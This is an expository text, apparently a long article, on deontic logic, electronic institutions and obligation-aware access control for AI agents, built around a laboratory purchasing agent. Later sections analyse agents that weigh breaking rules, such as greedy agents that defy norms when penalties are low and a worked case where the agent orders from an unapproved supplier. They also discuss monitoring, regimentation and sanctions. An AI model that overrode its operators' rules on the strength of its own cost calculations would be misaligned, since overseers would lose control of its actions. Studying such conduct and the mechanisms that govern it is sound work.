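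Rule A raises the same question. Suppose a second agent can spend up to 2,000 euros of the shared 5,000 a day, and the purchasing agent may place any order that keeps the total within budget. An order of 3,000 euros guarantees this whatever the second agent spends, but an order of 5,000 stays within budget only if the second agent spends nothing. The 4,300-euro glassware order on Monday morning is lawful if an order only has to make staying within budget possible, and unlawful if it has to guarantee it.

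In Shi's definitions, an action ensures φ if φ holds in every next state the action can lead to, whatever the other agents do. It admits of φ if φ holds in at least one such state. Permissions about φ also differ in how many actions they cover:

| | Actions that ensure φ | Actions that admit of φ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is permitted | The agent has a permitted way to guarantee φ | The agent has a permitted action that leaves φ possible |
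| Every one is permitted | The agent may use any action that guarantees φ | The agent may use any action that leaves φ possible |

Shi calls the upper row weak permission and the lower row strong permission, which differs from the usage above. None of the four can be defined from the other three, unless there is a single agent whose actions have certain effects. A language with only one permission operator therefore omits some of them.

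The difference between the rows matters most for the purchasing agent. "You may restock the glassware" could mean that at least one way of restocking is permitted, and the agent has to find it. It could also mean that every way that works is permitted, including ordering from an unapproved supplier. A human buyer would assume the narrower meaning, but an agent that searches over plans needs it stated explicitly.

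### Repairing rule D with conditional obligation

Almost all deontic logicians now accept that the standard system cannot represent a duty like the one in line 3 of the derivation. One repair introduces a two-place operator, O(q | p), for "q is obligatory given p". Bengt Hansson's semantics of 1969 ranks worlds from better to worse and makes O(q | p) true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation looks at the best worlds overall. For the laboratory, this ranking is enough:

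1. No unapproved order and no alert
2. An unapproved order, followed by an alert
3. An unapproved order without an alert, or an alert without such an order

The best worlds contain no unapproved order, which gives O¬u. The best worlds without an unapproved order contain no alert, which gives O(¬a | ¬u). The best worlds with an unapproved order contain an alert, which gives O(a | u). Rules B and D are now consistent with each other and with Monday's order.

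Two detachment rules lead to opposite conclusions about what the agent should do at 11:31. Factual detachment derives Oq from p and O(q | p), so it would oblige the agent to send the alert. Deontic detachment derives Oq from Op and O(q | p), so it would oblige the agent to stay silent, because the agent ought not to have ordered. Accepting both rules restores the contradiction. Hansson's semantics supports only deontic detachment, so it still describes what would have been ideal, which the agent can't use as an instruction.

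Factual detachment has its own problem, which James Forrester raised in 1984. Someone who is going to commit a murder ought to do it gently, but that hardly gives them a duty to murder gently. Suppose the laboratory adds that any unapproved order must use the encrypted payment channel. If the agent is about to place such an order but could still refrain, factual detachment gives it a duty to order through that channel, and by inheritance it then has a duty to place the order.

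Many logicians compromise by detaching the obligation only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. From then on, only worlds that are still possible count. After 11:30, all of these worlds contain the order and the best of them also contain the alert, so the agent has to send an alert. The designer must decide whether an order is settled on submission or at the end of a cancellation period. The monitor must also log the breach of rule B as it happens, because "do not place this order" is no longer one of the agent's current duties once the order is irrevocable.

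José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a more elaborate semantics for contrary-to-duty obligations. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some conditions of that semantics, and Carmo and Jones's 2022 revision. Even specialists find it hard to keep such systems consistent by hand.

### Input/output logic

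David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different course in 2000. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (condition, content) rather than a formula. A set of such pairs works like a device that takes in facts and puts out obligations. Rules B and D become

(⊤, ¬u), (¬u, ¬a) and (u, a),

where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes four ways to run the device. The simplest draws all logical consequences of the facts, collects the content of every norm whose condition is among them, and draws the consequences of that collection. Given the fact u, it puts out ¬u and a: the agent should not have placed the order, and it must alert the officer. A compliance officer would want to know both. The pair (¬u, ¬a) stays idle because ¬u is not a fact. The order doesn't turn up among the obligations either, as it could if the norms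 were ordinary implications and the program pooled facts with conclusions.

Another operator adds reasoning by cases. For example, a monitor may be able to determine that the order went to one of two unapproved suppliers, but not which one. If a separate norm for each supplier requires an alert, the simplest operator outputs nothing, while this one outputs the duty to alert.

A "reusable" operator treats obligations as facts and feeds them back into the input, so one duty can trigger another. With rule D, this adds ¬u to an input that already contains u. The contradiction triggers every norm, so the output includes both a and ¬a. Constrained versions avoid this by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. On Monday, they drop (⊤, ¬u) and output only the duty to alert. The laboratory might reasonably use the simplest operator to record breaches and a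 constrained one to determine what the agent should do next.

In this approach, obligations exist only as outputs, so it is unclear how to combine them with other operators, for instance to state that an agent believes it has a duty.

### Defeasible rules and chains of reparation

Defeasible logic works with rules that hold unless a contrary rule prevails, and a priority relation records which rule beats which. Its deontic version can put a duty and its remedy in one rule:

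⇒ ¬u ⊗ a

The agent ought not to order from unapproved suppliers (¬u), and if it does, it ought to alert the officer (a). A program first checks that no stronger rule defeats the obligation ¬u. If the obligation stands and the facts include u, the program moves to the next link in the chain and derives the obligation a. The laboratory could add a further link, such as suspending the agent's account, for the case where no alert arrives. A separate rule, ¬u ⇒ ¬a, forbids false alarms. It does not apply on Monday, so it does not contradict the obligation to alert the officer.

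The chain differs slightly from rule D. Suppose the managers decide that rule E overrides rule B in a shortage. The obligation ¬u then no longer applies, so the order violates nothing, the program never reaches the second link, and the agent is not obliged to raise an alert. Rule D requires the alert either way, so to keep that meaning the laboratory has to write u ⇒ a as a separate rule.

*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) explains why a system must distinguish exceptions from violations. It counts acting against a defeasible obligation as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it. Software that always applies the more specific rule, without making this distinction, could treat the duty to alert after an unapproved order as an exception to rule B and conclude that nobody had done anything wrong. Neither B nor E is more specific, so the conflict between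 them still needs a stated priority.

### Answer set programs

Answer set programming is a way of solving problems by stating rules and constraints and letting a solver find every combination of facts that satisfies them. It has two kinds of negation: "not p" succeeds when the program cannot prove p, while "-p" requires proof that p is false. Gupta and colleagues write obligations as constraints that exclude unacceptable worlds, and switch off a constraint once someone has violated it. By their method, rules B and D and Monday's order become

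```
u :- not -u, not u.
:- -u, not -a.
:- u, not a.
u.
```

The first line excludes any world in which the agent has not refrained from ordering, unless the rest of the program establishes that it did order. The middle lines are the two halves of rule D. If the solver may choose whether the agent sends an alert, it finds a single acceptable world, in which the agent orders and alerts. This is how Gupta and colleagues resolve Chisholm's puzzle with little formal machinery. They answer Ross by saying that a program should not introduce "or delete the order" without a basis in fact.

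The program is simple, but when the first constraint is switched off, the solution doesn't show that the agent broke rule B, so a monitor needs an extra marker for each breach. Gupta and colleagues show such a marker in a longer version of their program. If the agent orders without sending an alert, there is no acceptable world at all, so a monitor can tell that something is wrong but not which duty failed. The method therefore suits an agent choosing a compliant plan better than a monitor reviewing what happened. When duties are incompatible, Gupta and colleagues let each one suspend the other. For B and E, this would give the laboratory two acceptable worlds and no reason to prefer either.

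*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly handles contrary-to-duty rules by accepting an obligation as a conclusion only if it is consistent with the facts.

### Agents with uncertain beliefs

All of this assumes that the program knows the facts. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) drops that assumption and simplifies the rest of the logic. Obligations apply only to atomic statements or to other norms, so "obliged to file or delete" is not a formula and Ross's inference cannot be made. An action may be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Conditional norms are explicit objects that take effect when their conditions hold.

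Belief operators let a rule distinguish between believing something and being unable to rule it out. A car could be forbidden to move right if it believes a cyclist is there or, more cautiously, if it cannot rule one out. For the purchasing agent, rule B could forbid orders from suppliers it believes to be unapproved, or from any supplier whose approval it cannot confirm. If the agent is unsure whether a supplier's approval has lapsed, only the second version forbids the order.

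The agent adds up the weights of the norms each option would violate, assuming the worst about whatever it doesn't know, and picks the option with the lowest total. Suppose the laboratory gives E a weight of 5, B a weight of 3 and D a weight of 1. In Monday's shortage, the total is 5 for doing nothing, 4 for ordering from the unapproved supplier without an alert, and 3 for ordering with an alert, so the agent orders and reports itself. Breaking B and D together always has a higher total than breaking B alone, which is how this system represents a contrary-to-duty obligation. But if B had a weight of 6, the agent would leave the shelf empty. The weights express priorities that the managers never stated. Because the weights are added, enough minor breaches can outweigh a serious one.

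Engesser and Ciabattoni show that the agent's choice is also the best one given the true facts if each norm depends on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are accurate. Under these conditions, standard optimisation software can find the choice. They also assume that an agent knows exactly what it believes, and justify this for artificial agents that have a consistent belief base and can inspect all of it. A language model has no such belief base, so a developer would have to build one outside the model.

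In the logic of *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), an agent that is uncertain about the world ought to take the action with the highest expected value. In the miners puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten if they guess right and kills all ten if they guess wrong, or leave both open, which kills one. A semantics based on best worlds obliges them to block one shaft or the other, because in the best worlds they block the correct one. In Cignarale's logic they ought to leave both open if value is the number of survivors and the shafts are equally likely, since blocking either shaft then has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9. The logic treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves other probabilities to future work.

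### How hard the reasoning is

A policy engine has to answer before each tool call, so inference must be fast. Deciding whether a set of formulas in standard deontic logic is consistent is PSPACE-complete, which means it needs only polynomial memory, but every known method can take exponential time. Input/output logic is easier. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) proves that deciding whether one norm follows from others is co-NP-complete for the four original operators and four variants. This is as hard as checking that a propositional formula is always true, and the proof shows how to translate the problem into a single formula that existing solvers can handle. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic without beliefs, satisfiability is NP-complete and validity is also co-NP-complete.

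Defeasible logic needs far less computation. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, shows that a program can compute all the conclusions of a set of propositional rules in time proportional to the size of the set. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives a linear bound for a version with strong and weak permissions and reparation chains. Defeasible logic is fast partly because it doesn't reason by cases. As a result, it could fail to derive the duty to alert when the monitor's data show only that one of two unapproved suppliers received the order, not which one.

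Checking one of Shi's permission formulas takes time proportional to the formula's length times the model's size. This can still be slow, because a model with 30 independent yes-or-no facts can have a billion states.

### Whether norms can have a logic

Some philosophers doubt that logic applies to commands. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) sets out the argument that Jørgen Jørgensen made in 1937. One sentence follows from others when their truth guarantees its truth. A command such as "Do not order from unapproved suppliers" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise or a conclusion. Yet people draw inferences from commands all the time. For example, if an agent must record every purchase order, and this is a purchase order, they conclude that the agent must record it.

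A common reply separates norms from statements about norms. A city that puts up a sign allowing an hour's parking creates a permission, while a passer-by who tells a driver "you may park here for an hour" reports that permission, and the report is true or false. Deontic logic could then be the logic of such reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this distinction does not settle the hard questions, such as whether a set of rules that requires p and requires q also requires both together.

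Other logicians replace "true" and "false" with "satisfied" and "not satisfied", or "valid" and "not valid". According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), this generally makes no practical difference to the structure of the logic. This partly answers the sceptic, since the calculus works without truth values, but it also means that relabelling cannot solve Chisholm's puzzle.

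In input/output logic, norms have no truth values and imply nothing, but logic still has a role. It is used only to prepare the facts that go in and unpack the obligations that come out. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) quotes Makinson and van der Torre's phrase for this role, "secretarial assistant". Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2007), in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic*, likewise want the semantics to centre on norms rather than ideal worlds.

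The sceptic's premise matters little for monitoring, because it is a matter of fact whether the trace contains an order from an unapproved supplier and whether an alert followed within the hour. The premise matters more when a program derives a duty that nobody wrote. In line 5 of the contradiction, for example, the agent ought to keep silent because it ought not to have ordered. Some of the systems above derive that duty and others do not, and no fact about the laboratory shows which of them is right, so the managers decide which unwritten duties their agent will have when they choose a system.

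## Electronic institutions

The logics above determine which duties follow from a set of norms, but none comes with a program that checks an agent's message and then delivers or refuses it. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona built one, modelled on Spanish fish auctions. An auction house can't control what its buyers want or how they reason, but it makes them bid in a fixed order and holds them to what they have said. The software counterpart is called an electronic institution. A designer draws its rules in ISLANDER, a graphical specification language. *AMELI* (2004), by Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, presents the middleware of the same name, which runs the specification and relays every message between the agents.

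### Scenes and the routes between them

Agents in an electronic institution act only by sending messages and by moving between conversations. Each message has a type (such as "inform" or "request"), a sender, a receiver and content. Physical acts also enter the system as messages. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues compare this to correspondence chess, in which a move counts once the player has communicated it, by whatever means.

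A scene is one kind of conversation, such as an auction, with a fixed protocol. The protocol is a directed graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each arc carries either a timeout or a message pattern with variables, and a pattern may come with constraints on the values. Formally, a scene is

s = ⟨R, CL, W, w₀, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩.

R is the set of roles, CL is the message language, and W is the set of states, with an initial state w₀ and final states W_f. An agent in role r can join only in the states WA_r and leave only in the states WE_r. Θ is the set of arcs, and λ labels each arc. The functions min and Max give the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role.

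A second graph, the performative structure, links the scenes. In Esteva and colleagues' double auction market, where both buyers and sellers submit prices, traders first enter a meeting room, where a trade manager matches them by the goods that interest them. They then pass through a transition into a trade room and become buyers or sellers on the way. Some transitions let each agent choose where to go next, while others make agents wait for one another and then send them into several scenes at once. The market has one meeting room but opens a new trade room whenever enough traders want the same commodity.

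According to Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, a designer can declare two roles incompatible, so that no agent plays both in one run of the institution. This matches static separation of duty in access control. The graphs also deny by default. Any message that no outgoing arc allows is forbidden, as Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004) explain in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*. An agent therefore needs strong permission, granted by an arc, for every message it sends.

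### One message through the double auction

AMELI is itself made up of software agents. Each participant has a governor, which is the only part of the system it can talk to. Each running scene has a scene manager, each transition has a transition manager, and one institution manager admits agents and opens new scenes. Together they maintain an execution state

Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩,

where Ag is the set of participating agents, Σ the running scenes, T the running transitions and Obl the pending obligations. For each running scene, Σ records the current state, the agents present with their roles, and the values that earlier messages gave to the variables. These values are the scene's context. An obligation is a triple ⟨ag, ι, s⟩, which means that agent ag has to send message ι in scene s.

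Suppose three sellers offer a commodity at 18, 19 and 21 euros, and the specification lets a buyer accept only the lowest offer. A buyer's agent tries to accept the 19-euro offer.

1. The agent sends the acceptance to its governor, which finds the message well formed and forwards it to the scene manager.
2. The scene manager looks for an arc out of the current state whose pattern fits the message. It finds one, but the constraint fails because 19 is not the minimum in the context. The governor reports the failure and the reason, and the scene stays where it was.
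3. The agent accepts the offer at 18 euros instead. The scene manager now moves the scene to its next state, adds the new values to the context and sends the message to the addressees' governors, which deliver it.
4. The buyer's governor reports success, adds an obligation to pay 18 euros and informs the agent of it.

The last step applies a norm. In ISLANDER, a norm has the form

done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ … ∧ done(s_m, γ_m) ∧ e₁ ∧ … ∧ e_k ∧ ¬done(s_{m+1}, γ_{m+1}) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(s_{m+n}, γ_{m+n}) → obl₁ ∧ … ∧ obl_p.

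Here done(s, γ) means that someone has sent a message matching pattern γ in scene s, and the e's are conditions on the variables. The obligations on the right hold from when the first group of messages has occurred until the second group has. The governor splits each norm into two rules. The first fires when the triggering messages have occurred. It adds the obligations and installs the second rule with the actual values filled in. The second fires when the agent sends the messages that fulfil the obligations, and it deletes both the obligations and itself. In the auction, paying the 18 euros removes the triple from Obl.

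### The purchasing agent in a scene

The laboratory could put its ordering into one scene that runs for a day. The purchasing agent and any helpers play the buyer role, and a program in front of the suppliers' ordering systems plays the order desk. In the table, x is an order number, s is a supplier, p is a price, and "spent" is the total of the day's orders, excluding any the desk has rejected.

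| State | Message or timeout | Constraint | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Buyer sends order(x, s, p) | s is approved and spent + p ≤ 5,000 | Placed |
| Placed | Desk sends confirm(x) | x is the latest order | Open |
| Placed | Desk sends reject(x) | x is the latest order | Open |
| Placed | Ten minutes pass | None | Unclear |
| Unclear | Buyer sends query(x) | x is the latest order | Placed |

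Unlike in role-based access control, the permitted next step depends on the conversation so far. After a timeout, the agent cannot retry the order and risk buying twice, because the only arc out of the unclear state is a query. Rule A can also be expressed, because the context holds the day's earlier orders and the constraint can add them up. Two helpers that each request 3,000 euros at the same moment cannot exceed the limit together, provided the scene manager handles their messages one after the other. The designer must also forbid a second running copy of the scene, which would start with an empty context and allow another 5,000 euros of orders.

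Rule C becomes a norm that connects this scene to a filing scene:

done(ordering, order(x, s, p)) ∧ ¬done(filing, file(x)) → obl(file(x), filing).

On Monday at 08:40, the agent orders the glassware as order 1. The order satisfies both constraints, and Obl now contains ⟨agent, file(1), filing⟩. At 11:30, the agent tries to order the reagent from an unapproved supplier. The scene manager refuses the message because the supplier constraint fails. Rule B holds and the shelf stays empty, as it did under role-based access control.

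Rule D can apply only if the laboratory lets such orders through. The laboratory would then drop the supplier constraint and send orders from unapproved suppliers to a state with an outgoing arc for an alert. No other state would have that arc, so the graph would prevent false alarms. A second norm would create the duty to alert, and only the one-hour limit would be missing.

The institution registers only messages, so it can apply Rule E only if a stock sensor or a storekeeper announces in a scene that the reagent has run out. A norm can then oblige the agent to order more.

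### Unmet obligations in AMELI

With the supplier constraint gone, the reagent order goes through as order 2 and adds a second triple, ⟨agent, file(2), filing⟩, to Obl. At 08:00 on Tuesday, the agent files the glassware record and its governor deletes the first triple. At 11:30 the 24 hours for the reagent record run out, but nothing happens, because the norm contains no deadline and AMELI has no rule that declares an obligation violated. The second triple stays in Obl, where the agent can look it up through its governor. The agent can even leave the institution without filing the record, because the condition Esteva and colleagues give for leaving is that the agent is no longer in any scene or transition.

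Other descriptions of AMELI suggest that it has more control over agents. *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions* (García-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2005) criticises it for imposing actions on agents when norms become active. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* (Criado, Argente and colleagues) says that governors prevent agents from violating their commitments. Both descriptions fit the protocol, which blocks every out-of-place message, but not the obligations in the 2004 design, which the governor only adds and removes. A governor can withhold a message that its agent has sent, but it cannot make the agent send one.

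A designer can use the graph to push the agent to file. For example, after each order the scene could move to a state whose only arc is file(x), so that the agent can't order anything else until it files. But this is stricter than Rule C, which gives the agent 24 hours, and a missing glassware record would now stop it from ordering the critical reagent within four hours. A less disruptive option is to open a separate filing scene for each order, with a 24-hour timeout that moves the scene to an "overdue" state, which a program or a person could act on. ISLANDER can at least verify before the run that agents can meet their commitments, because it checks that they can reach the scenes where they have to do so.

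García-Camino and colleagues added what was missing in a richer norm language. In it, rule C reads roughly as follows:

```
OBLIGED( utter(filing, open, file(X)) BEFORE 24 hours
         IF uttered(ordering, open, order(X, S, P)) )
```

When the order occurs, the program records the obligation and schedules a check for the deadline. If the record is still missing then, the check adds a violation to the list of facts, and another rule can impose a sanction. In the worked example, the sanction takes 100 units from the offender's credit. A program in this language would have detected the missing reagent record at 11:30 on Tuesday. The norm engine existed as a working prototype, but its integration with AMELI was left for later.

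### Blocking violations or responding to them

This extension is part of a wider disagreement about regimentation. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) object that institutions built from constraints severely limit agents' autonomy. They propose two kinds of rule instead. An integrity constraint describes a situation that should not occur, and the institution records a violation when it does. A dialogical constraint then obliges an enforcer agent to respond, for instance by taking 50 credits from an agent that smokes in a scene. A further integrity constraint can cover the case where the enforcer neglects this duty. Their published translation of an obligation with a deadline needs correcting because it does not require that the deadline has passed. Taken literally, it would count every such obligation as violated until the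 agent fulfilled it.

Criado and colleagues list several reasons for leaving violations possible. An institution cannot control everything that agents do, an agent may gain by violating a norm, and a violation sometimes helps the organisation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, add that a designer can list constraints that fit every situation only in a small, controlled environment. Their example is a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to cross on a green light while a car is running the red. They also warn that digital systems make it tempting for institutions to turn norms for people into hard constraints, which makes civil disobedience impossible.

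Defenders of regimentation can point to markets. Noriega, in *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006), describes a fish auction in which buyers' agents can choose only which admissible message to send and what values to put in it. He considers that enough for an auction, where strict enforcement makes the market fair and reliable for its clients. Fornara and colleagues likewise think electronic markets may need full regimentation, whereas conflict resolution may not.

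The argument from autonomy is weak for the laboratory, which does not owe its purchasing agent the freedom to break rules. The functional argument is stronger, because regimenting rule B would prevent the emergency purchase, and the managers might prefer an order they can review to an empty shelf. According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, a designer can prevent unwanted behaviour only with full control over the agent, and otherwise has to detect and handle violations. The laboratory controls the ordering interface but not the agent's decision to write a record, so it can either regiment or enforce rules A and B, but can only enforce rule C. Criado and colleagues describe systems that mix the two approaches, regimenting the norms that protect the integrity of the application and enforcing the rest.

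Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues want each violation to come with a plan that includes both sanctions and repairs, which are actions that return the system to an acceptable state. If a record is missing, for example, a program could file it from the order data, which would help the laboratory more than deducting credit from the agent.

### Agents that decide whether to comply

*Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) argues that sanctions are necessary because autonomous agents may not comply with norms. Sanctions work only if agents respond to them, and researchers have modelled such agents in several ways. In the GAMA simulation platform, each agent has an obedience value and follows a norm only if that value is above the norm's threshold. García-Camino and colleagues mention "greedy" agents from earlier work, which comply with whichever set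 of norms benefits them most.

A greedy agent gains by breaking a norm whenever the benefit exceeds q × c, where q is the probability that the institution detects the breach and c is the penalty. With a penalty of 100 credits and one breach in ten detected, any breach worth more than 10 credits is profitable. Heavier sanctions make contracts riskier and can discourage agents from signing them, so ANTE, a framework for electronic contracts that Fornara and colleagues describe, adjusts its sanctions to how agents behave. An agent built on a language model may have no stake in credits. Its developer would have to make it account for the penalty in its planning, or the institution could use a response that works regardless, such as withdrawing a permission.

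Slavkovik and colleagues give the agent a finer method that compares options in pairs using two scores. The justifying weight JW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly the agent's reasons support choosing a over b. The requiring weight RW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly they count against choosing b. Option a is acceptable against b if JW(a ∥ b) ≥ RW(b ∥ a), and decisive if RW(a ∥ b) > JW(b ∥ a).

On Monday, the agent can either order the reagent and report it, or obey rule B. Suppose the reasons for ordering have a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 5, and the reasons for obeying, including the penalty, have a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Ordering is then acceptable, because its justifying weight is at least the requiring weight of obeying (6 ≥ 3). It is also decisive, because its requiring weight exceeds the justifying weight of obeying (5 > 4). If a heavier penalty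 raises both weights for obeying by 1, ordering is still acceptable but no longer decisive, and the agent may do either. A single total of costs, like the one in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, can't distinguish an option that is allowed from one that is required. Both methods need someone to supply the numbers.

The other half of the 2026 proposal concerns the institution. Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four kinds, each with its own response:

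| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that help people detect breast cancer, and accept the ban | Sanction, and a record for whoever reviews the rule |
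| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and no influence on reform |

Their design separates the norms, which determine whether there was a breach, from the enforcement policy, which determines which justifications lift the penalty. The laboratory's managers could therefore record the disputed reagent order as a breach of rule B and waive the penalty because no approved supplier had the reagent, rather than decide that rule E overrides rule B. The breach would stay visible, and a series of waived breaches might persuade them to approve the supplier.

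The classification relies on what the agent says about its own conduct. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so the result depends heavily on the requirement that a justification be relevant, match the recorded account and not contradict reliable evidence. The default is also harsh, because a breach without a validated reason counts as direct disobedience. If the agent forgot the reagent record and offered no excuse, the institution would treat the lapse as deliberate. Slavkovik and colleagues have not built the system, since they thought a toy version would teach them little, and they leave appeals against its decisions to future work.

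### Applications and later versions

MASFIT, a system for trading fish, came closest to the original idea. It let remote buyers use software agents to bid in several Catalan fish markets at once, under the same rules as the people in the auction hall. Noriega reported in 2006 that it was working and being tested with users, but that commercial deployment still depended on the technology supplier's business model. MASFIT also shows how a real institution can handle obligations that AMELI cannot enforce. A buyer who wins an auction is obliged to pay, but no software can force the payment, so the market required buyers to set up a credit line or similar guarantee when they signed their contract, and drew on it if they defaulted.

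Criado and colleagues describe mWater, a market for rights to use water, built with the same tools. One of its norms, which closely resembles rule C, requires the parties to register each transfer of a right within 15 days of signing. But under a local rule, the parties must start the registration themselves. If a farmer sells a right and neither side registers the sale, nothing stops the seller from continuing to use the water. This use happens outside the institution, which detects it only when someone complains. The proposed remedy is a grievance scene, where another water user can start a dispute. The laboratory would face the same problem if its agent bought supplies with a card on a website that the order desk doesn't control.

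Other projects applied the approach inside organisations. Noriega describes work in progress on a hotel's information system, with a separate institution for each business unit, and Robles Pompa wrote a doctoral thesis on large enterprise systems of this kind. The biggest system Noriega discusses is Compranet, which Mexico's federal government uses for its purchasing and which became fully functional around 2002. He counts it as an electronic institution because it structures every procurement as a sequence of official messages with deadlines, although no software agents take part in running it. Compranet also allows more discretion than MASFIT and relies on publicity, opposed interests and penalties to make participants follow the rules.

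The infrastructure changed mainly in how it handled norms. *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, published in 2006 by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, presents a rule language that manages permissions and prohibitions explicitly alongside obligations. In the later toolset that Fornara and colleagues describe, a designer can write norms separately from the scene graphs. An inference engine first tests each message. It rejects messages that break a regimented norm, takes corrective action if a message violates a norm that agents are able to break, and passes the rest to the scene. Corrective actions can express contrary-to-duty rules such as rule D. Further proposals dealt with conflicts between norms and would replace the central infrastructure with a peer-to-peer network, which was still being built when Fornara and colleagues wrote.

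It is harder to establish why few of these systems went into regular use. MASFIT was delayed for commercial reasons, and it required one contract between the technology supplier and the markets and others between the markets and their buyers. An institution of this kind works only if someone has the authority to make every participant go through it. Noriega also acknowledges a limitation of his approach: it assumes that agents interact repeatedly through fairly stable processes, and the resulting controls are unnecessary in some cases and unacceptable in others. Fish auctions and public tenders satisfy this assumption because people had settled their procedures long before anyone automated them. Agents that plan their own steps often violate it. If the purchasing agent finds a supplier that takes orders only after negotiation, AMELI will reject the agent's first counter-offer unless a designer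 has added a negotiation scene.

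## Obligations attached to access rights

An electronic institution can keep a list of obligations only for agents whose conversations a designer has scripted in advance. Access control needs no such script, and *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2006) showed how to add obligations to it without deontic logic. In this model, a rule that permits an action can also state what someone must do afterwards. Before allowing an action, the system checks that everyone with an outstanding obligation will still be allowed to carry it out.

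### Obligations as records

An obligation is a tuple

obl(s, a, O, [t_s, t_e]),

which means that subject s must perform action a on the objects O between times t_s and t_e. It is always in one of four states:

- **Invalid:** the deadline had already passed when the system assigned the obligation.
- **Pending:** the obligation is valid, and the subject can still meet the deadline.
- **Fulfilled:** the subject performed the action within the time window.
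- **Violated:** the window closed without the action.

A policy rule has the form

a(st, s, O) ← cond : F_obl.

A rule permits subject s to perform action a in system state st if the rule's condition holds. Performing the action creates the obligations that the function F_obl returns, which may fall on other subjects. The system refuses any action that no rule permits. If several rules permit an action, the subject can choose which rule to use, and therefore which obligations the action creates.

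Irwin and colleagues illustrate this with a system for reviewing conference papers:

| Action | Who may perform it | Obligations it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a paper to a reviewer | The programme chair, if the reviewer is not an author | The reviewer must submit a review between 1 June and 15 July |
| Submit a review | Any reviewer who is not an author | The same reviewer must discuss the paper on 22 July and vote on 23 July |
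| Discuss a paper | Any reviewer who is not an author | None |
| Vote on a paper | Anyone who has reviewed it | None |

On 1 June the chair assigns three papers to Alice, which creates three pending obligations to review them. She reviews the first paper on 10 July, which fulfills that obligation and creates new ones to discuss the paper and vote on it. If she never reviews the third paper, that obligation becomes violated on 16 July. Bob, who was not assigned the first paper, may also review it, but if he does, he must also discuss it and vote on it.

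The laboratory's rule C, which requires a record of each order within 24 hours, takes two policy rules:

order(agent, x) ← agent has the buyer role : {obl(agent, file, x, [now, now + 24 hours])}

file(agent, x) ← agent has the record keeper role : ∅

With these rules, the system marks the missing reagent record as a violation once 11:30 on Tuesday has passed, which AMELI would not have done.

### Why a duty needs a deadline

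The model leaves out prohibitions. In a centralised system, every request goes through a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses it, so a prohibition can become a condition for access, as rule B did in the attribute-based policy. A positive duty cannot be converted this way. As Irwin and colleagues point out, if the system could cause the required action, it would be the system's action and not the user's, so the system can only monitor whether the user complies.

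A monitor can detect that an agent has violated an obligation only once the agent can no longer meet it. An agent can always still meet an obligation that has no deadline, so Irwin and colleagues include a time window in every obligation.

Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi reach a similar result from a more general definition in *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs*. They represent an obligation by the set of infinite runs of the system that satisfy it. An obligation is violated at some point in a run if no possible continuation satisfies it, and this can happen only if the obligation is a safety property. If a developer must return a file eventually, a monitor can detect that the developer has fulfilled the duty, but not that the developer has violated it. If the duty has a deadline, the monitor can detect both. The one exception is that a duty without a deadline is violated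 once the system allows no continuation that fulfils it. For example, if the laboratory deletes the agent's account and the system has no way to restore it, an unfiled record becomes a violation at that moment.

The treatment of prohibitions is also limited because it assumes that the monitor controls the forbidden action. Irwin and colleagues accept that distributed systems need explicit prohibitions more. *Obligations to enforce prohibitions* (Pieters, Padget and colleagues, 2013) considers people outside an organisation's control. An office can't give a thief a policy to follow, so it turns the ban on stealing laptops into duties for its employees, such as locking the door when they leave. Even then, a thief could enter while an employee is present and be left alone with the laptop when the employee locks up. Rule B has a similar gap for card purchases outside the ordering system, so the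 laboratory would have to give someone the duty of checking the card statements.

### Accountability

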